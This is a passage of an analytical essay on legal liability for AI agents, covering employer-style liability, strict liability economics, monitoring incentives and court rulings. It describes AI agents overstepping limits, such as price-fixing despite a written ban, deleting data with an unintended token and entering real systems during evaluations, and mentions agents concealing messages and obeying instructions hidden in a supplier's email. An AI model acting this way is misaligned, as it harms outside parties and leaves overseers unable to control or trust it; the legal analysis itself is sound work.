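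Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a corporation that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued, and each of its official acts would carry a digital certificate linking the act to the company. In the timber case, the purchasing agent would operate an A-corp belonging to the furniture maker, and the sawmill would sue the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect the threat of losing money and computing power to make the AI systems in charge more careful, since those systems need both to achieve their goals. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability cannot deter AI agents. Either way, the proposal would weaken the pressure on deployers. The human owners would be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That is close to a negligence standard, and the furniture maker would certainly cite its written ban in its defense. If the A-corp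 had little money, the sawmill might also recover less than it would from an ordinary employer.

### Agents that follow the law

All of these proposals take effect after the harm. In *Law-Following AI 4*, Cullen O'Keefe (2022) prefers that developers build agents that obey the law in the first place. He gives four reasons not to rely on vicarious liability, among them that an agent able to take its principal's liability into account could also hide what it did, and that legal scholars disagree about whether the doctrine covers AI. He also argues that a human employee is personally liable alongside the employer, so an agent restrained only through its principal would be under fewer constraints than a person doing the same work.

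O'Keefe finds his fourth reason the most decisive. Vicarious liability can restrain the agent's own choices only if the agent can predict when its acts would count as violations. An agent that can predict this could refrain from violations without estimating what they would cost its principal. This simpler design also removes the reward for concealment. The timber agent could reduce the chance that the furniture maker pays by hiding the messages, but it would still have broken the law.

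A law-following agent would also do better than the furniture maker's ban in the timber case. "Never contact competitors" forbids some harmless acts, such as buying a rival's surplus stock, but doesn't cover some illegal ones, such as fixing prices through a broker who talks to both sides. An agent that understood antitrust law could buy the stock and would refuse to fix prices through the broker.

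However, O'Keefe's argument is about what goes into the agent's reasoning. An employer's liability also gives incentives to the people who choose, equip and supervise the agent, and he accepts that these incentives seem important. If a developer's training failed and the agent fixed prices anyway, the sawmill would still need someone to sue.

### The scope of an agent's job

If courts did adopt the comparison with employees, they would have to decide what an agent's job includes. Human jobs have unwritten limits. A bookkeeper's training, hours and place of work, for example, all help a court see where the job ends. But a general-purpose model that buys timber could also write software, negotiate a lease or look for weaknesses in the sawmill's network. A court couldn't infer the model's job from its abilities, so it would have to rely on the deployer's text much more than it relies on an employee's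 job description.

A system prompt usually contains both of the things that Lord Dunedin distinguished. "You buy timber for our two factories" sets the sphere of the work, and "never contact competitors" regulates conduct within it. Without the second sentence, the agent would still be a timber buyer, so the ban limits only how it does the job, and fixing timber prices falls within that job. An agent told only to compare prices and never to place orders would be closer to the London bus conductor if it bought timber.

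A deployer could easily try to avoid liability by beginning every system prompt with "You are authorized only to make lawful purchases that harm nobody". If courts accepted that as a definition of the agent's job, no wrong would fall within it. Victims would also be worse off than when a human employee acts outside the scope of the job, because they cannot sue the agent as they could the employee. They could sue only the company, and would have to prove that it was careless.

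Courts would therefore need evidence other than the prompt. *Acting with AI* suggests the interaction log, which a court could use to infer where the agent departed from the work its user had authorized. The agent's permissions are probably as informative. If the furniture maker connected its agent to a platform where traders message one another, it equipped the agent to deal with other traders, whatever instructions the prompt contained. Permissions cannot settle every case, though. Morrisons escaped liability even though it had given Skelton the payroll data, and the PocketOS agent used a token nobody had meant to give it.

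The deployer's text will always have gaps. Gabison and Xian note that it is impractical to anticipate every situation in a task specification, and that the gaps leave room for harmful side effects. Employers' instructions have gaps too, but employers can expect a new employee to know without being told that some information is confidential. Gabison and Xian doubt that an AI agent can make such distinctions unless someone spells them out.

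Motive may be easier to assess for software than it was in the human cases. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, the test is whether the worker meant to serve the employer at all. Alston & Bird describe a rogue agent as one that may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods it had no authority to use. The timber agent fixed prices to buy cheaply, which was its job. Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations when they got into real systems, so they resembled the Australian farm worker who lit his fire in the wrong place. The hard case is an agent that obeys an outsider, for instance by following instructions hidden in a supplier's email, because it is then serving the outsider's purpose. Judge Friendly's test would handle this case better than section 7.07, because falling for such tricks is a characteristic risk of using agents that read email.

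### What courts have decided

In the three best-known rulings, the courts did not apply respondeat superior to an AI agent. They decided on other grounds, and none let the company avoid liability by pointing to its own text.

The earliest case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission", and found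 that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

Air Canada was liable for its own negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal reached that finding even though Air Canada had told it nothing about how the chatbot worked, so in practice the standard was close to strict liability. The correct policy was one click away, but Air Canada could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defense failed because it never produced them. A company that did produce its contract terms might do better. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

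The Munich regional court's judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), concerned the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection.

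The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to the public, and only Google could influence the algorithms. German law does not require fault for an order to stop such an interference, so it did not matter that no person had done wrong, though a claim for damages would normally require fault. When the court weighed freedom of opinion, it gave the summary less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction.

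Google argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. It added that the text gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so a company that prints a prominent warning might have a slightly better defense. The judges also doubted that Google could call the feature useful while expecting everyone to check it. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

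Four days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over similar summaries. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that the Berlin judges thought users understood the text as a summary of other people's websites. Users' supposed knowledge therefore worked as an unwritten disclaimer in Berlin but not in Munich, though the legal claims differed. Even the Munich reasoning may not apply to an ordinary deployer, because Google both trained and deployed its system. A furniture maker renting another company's model has no influence over its algorithms.

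In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the written prohibition came from Amazon, which objected to the agent. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon tried to keep the assistant out with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued under the hacking statute and won a preliminary injunction. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the central passage, in which the judges call the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since a tool cannot access a computer in the statute's sense, the court decided that the user was the one doing so.

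Amazon's letter to Perplexity therefore gave Amazon no claim under the hacking statute, at least at this stage. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service. It also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does. The assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", according to a passage reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), so the outcome might differ for an agent that works unsupervised for days.

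If the user of a tool is the one who acts, a business that sends an agent to someone else's website is more exposed than the company that supplied the agent. That helps the case for deployer liability, but suppliers can exploit it. The court relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, because the user's browser stood between them. The law firm WSGR concludes that companies operating such agents should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents visit. A supplier could follow that advice by rerouting its traffic through its customers' computers, without changing what its agents do.

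## The economic case that strict liability rewards precautions that work

A supplier that reroutes its traffic through its customers' computers is spending money to change who is liable, not to prevent harm. In a simple economic model, strict liability encourages real precautions over that kind of spending more than the alternatives do. Workers' compensation gives some evidence on whether firms behave as the model predicts, because American employers have paid for injuries under it largely regardless of fault for about a century.

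### Precautions and expected harm

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the model with three quantities. A firm spends x on precautions. The chance of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm H. The expected cost to everyone, counting both the precautions and the harm, is:

x + p(x)H

The best level of precaution is the x that minimizes this sum. Below that level, another dollar of precaution would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm, and above it, less than a dollar.

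Under strict liability, the firm pays x for precautions and H whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is therefore x + p(x)H, the same as society's, so a firm that minimizes its own costs chooses the level of precaution that is best for society. The court only has to measure the harm and doesn't have to work out that level. The result still holds if x covers many precautions, or if a precaution reduces the size of the harm rather than its chance, as a backup does.

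Under negligence, the firm pays H only if it took less care than the courts require. If the courts set the standard at the best level, the firm will meet it and go no further, because spending less would make it liable for the harm and it already owes nothing once it meets the standard. So in this simple version both rules lead to the same level of care.

A court needs to know more to apply negligence correctly than to apply strict liability. It must calculate the best level of care and find out what the firm did. If the court can't observe a precaution, it can't include it in the standard of care, so the firm has no legal reason to take it. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. Under strict liability, the driver still has a reason to check, because every accident he avoids saves him money.

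### An example firm

Suppose a company's AI agent has a 10 percent chance each year of causing outsiders a $100 million loss through an act that would count as a wrong if an employee did it. (The numbers are invented.) Expected harm is $10 million a year. The company can adopt a written policy forbidding the harmful acts, which costs $0.2 million a year and cuts the chance to 9.9 percent. Or it can buy access limits and testing, which cost $2 million and cut the chance to 4 percent.

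Under strict liability, the company's expected yearly cost is $10 million if it buys neither precaution, $10.1 million if it buys the policy, and $6 million if it buys the limits ($2 million for the limits and $4 million in expected damages). The company therefore buys the limits. It would not add the policy afterwards. If the policy reduced the remaining risk in the same proportion, from 4 percent to 3.96 percent, it would save $40,000 in expected damages but cost $200,000.

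Now suppose that a written prohibition is a complete defense to strict liability. The company then spends $0.2 million on the policy, owes no damages, and takes no other precautions. Outsiders bear an expected loss of $9.9 million. The total cost to society is $10.1 million, slightly more than if the company had done nothing, because the policy cost $0.2 million and prevented only $0.1 million of expected harm.

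Under negligence, the result depends on the court. Under a common test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, a firm is careless if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. The limits cost $2 million and prevent $6 million of harm, so leaving them out is careless. If the court can make this comparison, the company buys the limits and owes nothing for the losses that still occur.

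A court that can see only the policy has no grounds for requiring the limits. If it applied Hand's test strictly, it wouldn't require the policy either, because the policy costs more than it saves, and the company would then spend nothing and owe nothing. If it accepted the policy as proof of reasonable care, the result would be the same as under a complete defense. The table gives the company's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars, and its last column assumes a court that accepts the policy as proof.

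| The company buys | Strict liability | Prohibition is a complete defense | Negligence, court can judge the limits | Negligence, court sees only the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Written policy | 10.1 | 0.2 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
| Access limits and testing | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The company chooses the lowest number in each column. The case for strict liability over negligence therefore depends a good deal on how much courts can observe. Software may leave better evidence than a driver's glances at his mirror. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, anyone could establish what the agent's token allowed it to do. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's internal risk assessments could supply the probabilities and losses in Hand's test, which are usually guesswork. It also suggests treating easily bypassed safeguards as evidence of carelessness where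 sturdier ones were feasible.

That would make negligence work better, but only if the records exist and are accurate. *Acting with AI* points out that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging. Some precautions also leave little trace even in good logs. A court could confirm that a company tested its agent, but would have more trouble deciding whether the tests were hard enough, or whether the engineer who approved the agent's requests had read them.

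Courts also sometimes misjudge the care they can see. Shavell shows that this tends to make firms take more care than the standard requires, because the extra care protects them if a court underestimates what they did. For an AI deployer, some of that extra care would probably be paperwork, which is cheap to produce and easy to show a judge.

### How much the firm uses its agents

Negligence has another weakness, which Shavell (1980) explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* with the example of driving. A driver who takes due care owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he ignores them when he decides how much to drive, even though each trip puts pedestrians at some risk. In a business, the effect works through prices. If careful taxi drivers don't pay for accidents, fares leave out that cost and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected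 cost of the accidents and demand falls.

Suppose the example company's agent is worth $5 million a year to it before any of these costs. Even with the limits, the agent costs society $6 million a year, so society would be better off without it. Under strict liability, the company bears that whole cost and drops the agent. Under negligence, it buys the limits for $2 million and keeps $3 million, while outsiders bear $4 million in expected losses. If a prohibition is a complete defense, the company keeps $4.8 million and outsiders bear $9.9 million in expected losses.

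One of the best precautions with an AI agent is not to give it certain tasks at all. Negligence law rarely addresses that choice. Courts judge how carefully someone did something and seldom how often they should have done it, partly because the right amount would be hard for a court to work out.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, conclude that only strict liability makes a firm count the full social cost when it decides how much to produce. Under employer-style liability, the deployer can ignore part of the risk, because the victim bears any loss an agent causes while behaving as well as a careful person would.

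American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that the requirement that the activity be uncommon is an error. Under that requirement, the legal argument for applying strict liability to AI agents would weaken as more companies used them. The employer rule has no such requirement, and courts apply it to common activities such as driving a van.

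### Why the employer should pay

In principle, strict liability for an employee's wrongdoing could fall on the employee. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, surveys the economic reasons for making the employer pay instead. If both could afford the damages and bargain easily with each other, it would hardly matter which of them was liable. For example, a bus driver who expected to pay for his own crashes would demand higher wages, so the company would have a reason to help him avoid crashing.

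Lewis Kornhauser and Alan Sykes showed in the early 1980s that holding only the worker liable gives too little incentive for care when the worker can't pay. A driver with $5,000 in savings has only $5,000 to lose, even if he causes $500,000 of damage, so he takes too little care. His employer has little reason to make him take more, because it pays only a slightly higher wage to compensate him for the risk to his savings. If the employer is liable, it faces the full $500,000, and it can supervise the driver, retrain him or cut back the service.

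An AI agent is an extreme case of a worker who can't pay damages. It owns nothing and earns no wage, so only its victims bear the losses it causes unless the law makes a company liable. Arbel and colleagues apply the same analysis to people who make and use AI agents.

Employers also tend to know more about the risks than their workers do, and can change things that workers can't. In one of Shavell's examples, a firm that transports hazardous waste can require its drivers to take a course, or buy a truck with a double-walled tank. A victim may be unable to show which of many employees caused the harm. The firm can often find out, and even when it can't, it can reduce accidents through better training. The same is likely true of a company that runs dozens of agents and holds all their logs.

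But some of this argument's conditions may not hold for AI deployers. Kraakman notes that holding an employer liable is unlikely to reduce accidents if the employer can't monitor the worker. Sykes adds that it might even reduce safety by lowering what the worker expects to pay. Shavell sees no general reason to presume that the hiring party is richer than the party doing the work, except where large firms employ individuals. An AI agent has no money, but the developer that trained it may have far more than a small deployer such as PocketOS. The developer can also reduce the risk in ways the deployer can't.

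*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes from Shavell's work the general rule that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that faces no liability will invest too little in preventing it. Deployer liability alone would therefore give developers too little incentive to prevent harm, apart from any pressure that comes through their customers.

Splitting the damages between them would only partly solve the problem. Shavell shows that if two firms act independently and share strict liability for the same harm, each takes too little care because neither pays for all of it. Suppose the example company and its developer each paid half of every loss. The access limits would then save the company $3 million a year instead of $6 million. The company would still buy them for $2 million but not for $4 million, even though society would still benefit at that price. Negligence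 avoids this problem if the courts set both standards correctly, because if only one company fell short, it would owe the whole loss.

### Workers' compensation and deaths at work

Before workers' compensation, an injured American worker generally had to prove that his employer had been negligent. Even then, he could lose if he had accepted the job's ordinary risks, if a fellow worker had caused the accident, or if he had been careless himself. Between 1911 and 1921, forty-three states replaced this system with laws that made employers pay for nearly all workplace injuries, whoever was at fault. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that the family of a man killed at work could previously expect about half a year of his earnings, and that under most of the new laws they received between two and eight years' worth. If the model is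 right, this increase should have led employers to prevent more deaths.

The best-known evidence that workers' compensation made work safer comes from decades after states adopted it. Moore and Viscusi (1989), in *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, combined a 1982 national survey of households with new federal data on deaths at work to estimate how death rates varied with the benefits employers had to fund. Leeth (2012), in *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, reports their main result, that 10 percent higher benefits were associated with 2 percent fewer deaths. Moore and Viscusi also calculated that death rates would rise by more than 20 percent without workers' compensation. That estimate is less secure, because every state had a workers' compensation law by 1948 and the 1982 data therefore included no state without one.

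Leeth compares this with the effect of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes safety rules and fines companies for breaking them. By most estimates, OSHA has reduced injuries by only 2 to 4 percent. He thinks the difference is unsurprising, since workers' compensation cost employers nearly $72 billion in 2010, while OSHA's penalties came to less than $150 million. The comparison is rough because one effect is measured in deaths and the other mostly in injuries, but it suggests that large payments for harm can affect safety more than small fines for breaking rules.

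Researchers prefer to count deaths because injury reports are unreliable and deaths are much harder to invent or conceal. When benefits rise, workers have more reason to file claims, and most studies find that reported injuries go up. Claims for sprains and back trouble, which are hard to diagnose, also jump on Mondays.

### Why more miners died

In coal mining, though, death rates rose. Fishback and Kantor describe an earlier study by Fishback that compared death rates in the twenty-three leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 as the states changed their laws. It controlled for mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days the mines were open. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28 percent higher death rate. Employers' liability laws, which kept the negligence system but weakened employers' defenses, were associated with a 20 percent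 higher rate, or one more death for every 965 men working an average year. Another researcher, Buffum, found increases of 19 and 25 percent respectively in a slightly different sample. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but Fishback and Kantor doubt that it explains the whole increase.

The laws had better results in other industries. Chelius studied deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles in twenty-six states from 1900 to 1940 and found that both kinds of law reduced them. Buffum reanalyzed Chelius's data with more controls, and in some versions of the analysis the effect of workers' compensation was too small to distinguish from zero. But he found that railroad accidents fell after a 1906 federal law made it easier for railroad workers to sue.

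Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents cheaply. Mine owners paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to put up roof props lost earnings, and some died because they tried to finish loading a car first. A careless miner who survived a roof fall would probably get little or nothing under the old system. Under the new one he would receive compensation, so he had less to lose by working faster and taking more risks.

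Mine owners could have prevented many of these deaths only by constantly sending supervisors to remote parts of the mine, where conditions kept changing. A supervisor needed a whole day to visit sixty miners, while a factory foreman could see sixty workers in about two hours. Factories could also put guards on their blades and gears. For many mine owners, paying compensation was cheaper than preventing the deaths.

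Mine owners did spend more on safety. They set up first-aid teams and expanded safety training, and insurers lowered their premiums in return. Fishback and Kantor judge that these efforts were "either cosmetic or insufficient". A mine owner could therefore be liable regardless of fault and still get lower premiums for measures that did not reduce deaths.

The coal result fits the model if victims can also take precautions. Shavell shows that full compensation under strict liability removes the victim's financial reason to be careful, and that a defense of contributory negligence, which denies damages to careless victims, can restore it. Workers' compensation abolished that defense. This problem should be smaller under deployer liability because most people whom an AI agent might harm could do little to protect themselves, although a business customer could keep its own backups. The developer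 can prevent some failures more cheaply than the deployer but, somewhat like the miner, might take less care to do so if the deployer always pays.

The difference in cost between mines and factories probably matters more for AI agents. Narrow permissions are like machine guards because a company can install them once and they work without anyone watching. A subtle mistake in the middle of a long task is more like a roof fall, because catching it may take constant attention from someone who understands the work. Strict liability would give a deployer good reason to narrow its agents' permissions, but the deployer might decide to pay for the harm from subtle mistakes instead of preventing them. In the model, that is the right decision if prevention costs more than the harm, so strict liability may not make agents safe in every respect.

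### Premiums that follow the employer's record

Most employers pay for workers' compensation through insurance, so a death or injury affects their costs only if the insurer raises their premium. Large firms' premiums depend heavily on their own claims, which is called experience rating, while the smallest firms pay a rate based on their industry and payroll. Comparing the two groups is a closer test of the model, because the legal rule is the same for both and only the amount they pay for their own accidents differs.

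Neuhauser (2012) estimated that a single $10,000 claim would raise an experience-rated employer's premium by about 16 percent, but an unrated employer's by only half a percent. He calculated that extending experience rating to more small employers would reduce their injuries and costs by 8 to 16 percent. In 2023, California's workers' compensation rating bureau, the WCIRB, studied employers that had recently become large enough for experience rating. Three years after their first rating, their claim frequency had fallen 17 percent more than that of unrated employers of similar size in similar industries.

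Both results support the model, though claims are not the same as injuries. Neuhauser describes his result as a real improvement in safety rather than a change in reporting. But an employer can also improve its record by discouraging claims, and a British Columbia study described on the Institute for Work & Health's page *Experience rating* found that injured workers often failed to claim.

Employers can also save money by listing a roofer as something safer, because premiums are higher for dangerous occupations. Makowsky and Bacon (2023) used federal accident investigations to measure how often workers died while doing tasks outside their official duties. When states raised the required benefits, which made insurance more expensive, workers' extra pay for that risk rose. Makowsky and Bacon take this as evidence that firms widely evade premiums by giving workers misleading job titles.

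A written policy can therefore save a firm money even under strict liability, if the firm's costs depend on what the policy says. The example company had no reason to buy a written policy under strict liability because it paid for losses directly. If an insurer paid for the losses instead and charged less to companies with a written policy, the company would buy one whenever the discount exceeded its $0.2 million price, however little harm it prevented.

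### What the firm has to know

The model assumes that every harm can be traced to the firm and that the firm can pay for it in full. Where either assumption fails, the firm takes too little care. The model also leaves out legal costs, which by several estimates Shavell cites are at least as large as the amount victims receive.

The argument also depends on the firm knowing which precautions work. The example company chose the access limits because it knew they would cut the chance of a loss to 4 percent, while the policy would cut it only to 9.9 percent. Suppose it wrongly believed that the policy would cut the chance to 5 percent. It would then expect a total cost of $5.2 million with the policy and $6 million with the limits, so it would choose the policy in good faith, even under strict liability.

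Experience would not correct the mistake quickly either. With only the policy in place, the company would have a 59 percent chance of going five years without a loss, and its managers might well conclude that the policy was working. With the limits, the chance would be 82 percent, so five years without a loss would be weak evidence of which measure the company needed.

Strict liability gives deployers a reason to test how often their agents ignore written policies. The mistaken choice costs the company $4.1 million a year on average, so it could reasonably pay a good deal for such tests. If the policy were a complete defense, the tests would be worth nothing to the company.

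## How strict liability can discourage monitoring

Testing and monitoring agents can also cost a company money by uncovering harm it must then pay for. The example company's figures don't include this cost because they are based on the assumption that the company paid for every loss its agents caused.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a firm held strictly liable for its employees' crimes may prefer not to monitor for them. Monitoring deters some crimes, which lowers the firm's expected penalties, but it also exposes more of the crimes that still occur, which raises them. If the second effect is larger, a firm that wants to minimize its costs won't monitor at all.

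Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls. Brokers who know about the tapes commit less fraud, but the tapes help prosecutors prove the fraud that still happens. The government first suspected an employee of the trading firm Princeton Newport because of the firm's own trading records, and later found evidence against the firm in its documents and taped calls.

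### When it pays not to look

Suppose victims and investigators trace only 30 percent of harm to the example company. Without precautions, the company then expects to pay $3 million a year instead of $10 million.

The company can spend $1 million a year to have staff review what the agent does. They catch some problems early, which cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 10 to 6 percent. Their records also allow outsiders to trace 80 percent of the harm that still occurs, so the company expects to pay $4.8 million a year in damages, or $5.8 million including the cost of monitoring. It declines to monitor, although monitoring would reduce the total expected cost to society from $10 million to $7 million a year.

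Even if monitoring were free, it would raise the company's expected damages from $3 million to $4.8 million, so its price is not the main obstacle. Larger penalties would widen the gap. If monitoring costs $1 million, it saves the company money only if outsiders either trace less than a third of the harm afterwards, which is hardly more than before, or could already trace more than 58 percent without the company's help. In the second case, the company would be paying for most of the harm anyway.

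The argument therefore applies mainly to hidden harm. PocketOS couldn't have concealed the deletion from customers whose bookings had vanished. In the price-fixing example, though, the sawmill sees only a low price for its timber, and the messages that explain it are in the buyers' records.

Poor tracing also discourages precautions unrelated to monitoring. The $2 million access limits prevent $6 million of expected harm a year, but the company saves only the share that outsiders would have traced to it. If outsiders trace 30 percent, the company saves $1.8 million, which is less than the limits cost, so it doesn't buy them. The limits pay for themselves only if outsiders trace more than a third of the harm.

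The standard remedy is to divide the damages by the chance of tracing the harm. The company would then owe $333 million for a $100 million loss, and the access limits would save it the full $6 million. But it would expect to pay $17 million a year with monitoring and $10 million without it, so it would have even more reason not to monitor.

Arlen and Kraakman find the same conflict in cases where monitoring does reduce a firm's liability. In one of their examples, monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance of detecting each from one in five to one in three. It prevents three wrongs, but the firm's expected liability falls by only a third of one penalty. A penalty high enough to make up for this would lead the firm to produce too little and overspend on other precautions.

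These results are theoretical, and companies have other reasons to monitor. For example, engineers need records to find out why an agent failed, and some customers will insist on them. But engineers can diagnose a failure without finding out who it harmed, and finding that out is the part of monitoring most likely to cost the company money.

### The mixed regime

A pure duty of care would remove the disincentive, because a firm that monitored properly would owe nothing for the harm that remained. The example company would spend $1 million on monitoring to avoid $3 million in expected damages. But it would then have no reason to buy the access limits, and it could ignore the remaining harm when deciding how much to use its agent.

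Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed regime they call composite liability. The firm pays for harm whether or not it monitored, but pays a heavier penalty if it failed to monitor, investigate or report. If we ignore the access limits and assume an ordinary penalty of $100 million, a company that monitors expects total costs of $5.8 million a year. A company that doesn't monitor has a 3 percent chance of paying the heavier penalty, so it will start monitoring if that penalty is more than about $193 million, or 1.93 times the ordinary one.

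With an ordinary penalty of $100 million, though, the company would still pay less than the full cost of the harm, because outsiders trace only 80 percent of it. Arlen and Kraakman would therefore adjust both penalties for the chance of tracing. The company would owe $125 million for a loss if it had monitored and $333 million if it had not. The table shows its expected yearly costs in millions of dollars, assuming that each measure reduces the risk by the same proportion whether the company uses it alone or with the other. Using both therefore lowers the chance of a loss to 2.4 percent. The duty of care in the third column covers only monitoring.

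| The company buys | Strict liability | Duty to monitor | Mixed regime | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Access limits | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 5.8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 4.9 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Only the mixed regime leads the company to adopt both monitoring and access limits. A court could in principle extend the duty of care to access limits, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that courts can judge most preventive measures well. Their example is pay, since a bonus that rewards good work may also reward profitable misconduct. Courts would face a similar problem in judging how hard an AI agent's instructions push it to finish a task. "Buy as cheaply as possible" is an ordinary instruction for a purchasing agent, and a court would struggle to say how much more cautious the wording should have been. A company that pays for the harm has a reason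 to work that out itself.

The heavier penalty must also be large enough to make the company report harm it has already found. By then it is too late to prevent the harm, and reporting only makes the company more likely to pay. Suppose reporting would cost the company $125 million, and the harm has a 50 percent chance of being discovered even if the company conceals it. The penalty for concealment must then be at least $250 million. If the chance is only 30 percent, the penalty must be at least $417 million.

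Arlen and Kraakman would often give separate credit for monitoring and reporting. Otherwise a company that expected to fail at one, perhaps because its engineers hide their mistakes, might give up on the other.

Their penalties are designed mainly for the government to impose. They note that private lawsuits raise further problems, since high damages can make victims less careful or attract frivolous claims. A legislature could partly address this by giving victims ordinary damages and having the company pay the rest as a fine.

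The harder problem is judging whether the monitoring was good enough. Arlen and Kraakman reply that a court only has to ask whether the firm left out a measure that would have been worth its cost, not design the ideal program. Oded (2010), in *Inducing Corporate Compliance*, is less confident, citing Kimberly Krawiec's work on how cheaply firms can imitate effective programs with "window dressing", which courts cannot always recognize. If he is right, the mixed regime could bring back compliance programs that exist only on paper, which strict liability was supposed to make worthless to firms.

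Oded would instead reduce the penalty only when a firm reports its own violation, which is much easier to verify. The discount would equal the enforcement costs that the report saves. Suppose the example company has found a $100 million loss, and an investigation would cost the government $5 million. If the company reports the loss, it pays $100 million. If it doesn't, it has only a 30 percent chance of paying $105 million, so it stays silent. The discount works only if the full penalty is also raised to about $350 million to account for the chance that concealed harm goes undetected.

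With a penalty that high, the company would have a reason to monitor too, because it can't report what it hasn't found. But a careful company that missed a problem would pay as much as one that never looked. Arlen and Kraakman add that companies might monitor too much under such a rule, to find violations before the government does.

### Penalties that destroy the firm

Hamdani and Klement (2008) argue in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* that the threat of being put out of business can weaken a firm's monitoring, even if larger penalties can make up for harm that goes undetected. Their main example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went out of business after a 2002 conviction for destroying documents related to Enron. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

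In their model, a firm has assets of 100 and two employees, each of whom will commit an offense if nobody monitors them. The government detects every offense. Moderate monitoring has a 20 percent chance of preventing each offense, and extensive monitoring has a 50 percent chance. The question is how much the firm would pay to move from moderate to extensive monitoring.

If a single offense ruins the firm, extensive monitoring reduces the chance of ruin from 96 to 75 percent, which is worth 21 to the firm. If each offense instead brings a fine of 50, extensive monitoring reduces expected fines from 80 to 50, which is worth 30. When only offenses by both employees ruin the firm, extensive monitoring is worth 39. The lighter penalties give the firm more reason to improve its monitoring, because under the harshest rule it gains nothing by preventing one offense if the other still occurs.

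Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh penalties can work well where a firm can prevent nearly all wrongdoing, or where the chance of conviction is low. Such penalties are most likely to backfire in large organizations, where someone will probably break the law however good the monitoring is.

A company that runs many AI agents may be in that position. Suppose it has 1,000 agents, each with an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of an incident that would destroy the company. Its chance of ruin that year is 99.3 percent. If better monitoring halved the risk from each agent, the chance would still be 91.8 percent, and the company might reasonably decide that the improvement wasn't worth much.

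Hamdani and Klement suggest that where a conviction would destroy a firm, the law should convict only for pervasive wrongdoing, which is better evidence that the firm failed to monitor. Pervasive wrongdoing is weaker evidence of this when the agents are software. Hundreds of employees are unlikely to break the same law at the same time by coincidence, but hundreds of copies of one model could easily make the same mistake before a reasonable monitor had time to react. If the copies kept making it for months, the evidence of poor monitoring would be much stronger.

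A related problem with the mixed regime is that a company that cannot afford the ordinary penalty has little reason to fear a heavier one. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government inspect such companies' monitoring programs and fine the companies if the programs are inadequate, even if no harm has occurred.

### What an agent's records reveal

Logs, evaluations, notes of near misses and incident reports are evidence of different things. A log of an agent's commands can show that the agent caused a particular loss, making it more likely that a victim can trace the harm. In Arlen's model, this increased chance of tracing discourages monitoring.

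An evaluation tests how an agent behaves, usually before the company relies on it. If an agent deleted data against instructions in 2 percent of tests, the result shows that the company knew of the risk, which could be damaging evidence in a negligence case. The company's knowledge matters much less under employer-style liability, because the company pays for the agent's wrong regardless of what it knew.

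The same is true of near misses, such as a deletion that an engineer cancels in time. Nobody has a claim because nobody suffered a loss, but the record could later show that the company had been warned. Employer-style liability would therefore make it somewhat safer than it is under negligence to test agents and record near misses, though it would not make keeping logs any safer. A regulator might still use the test results.

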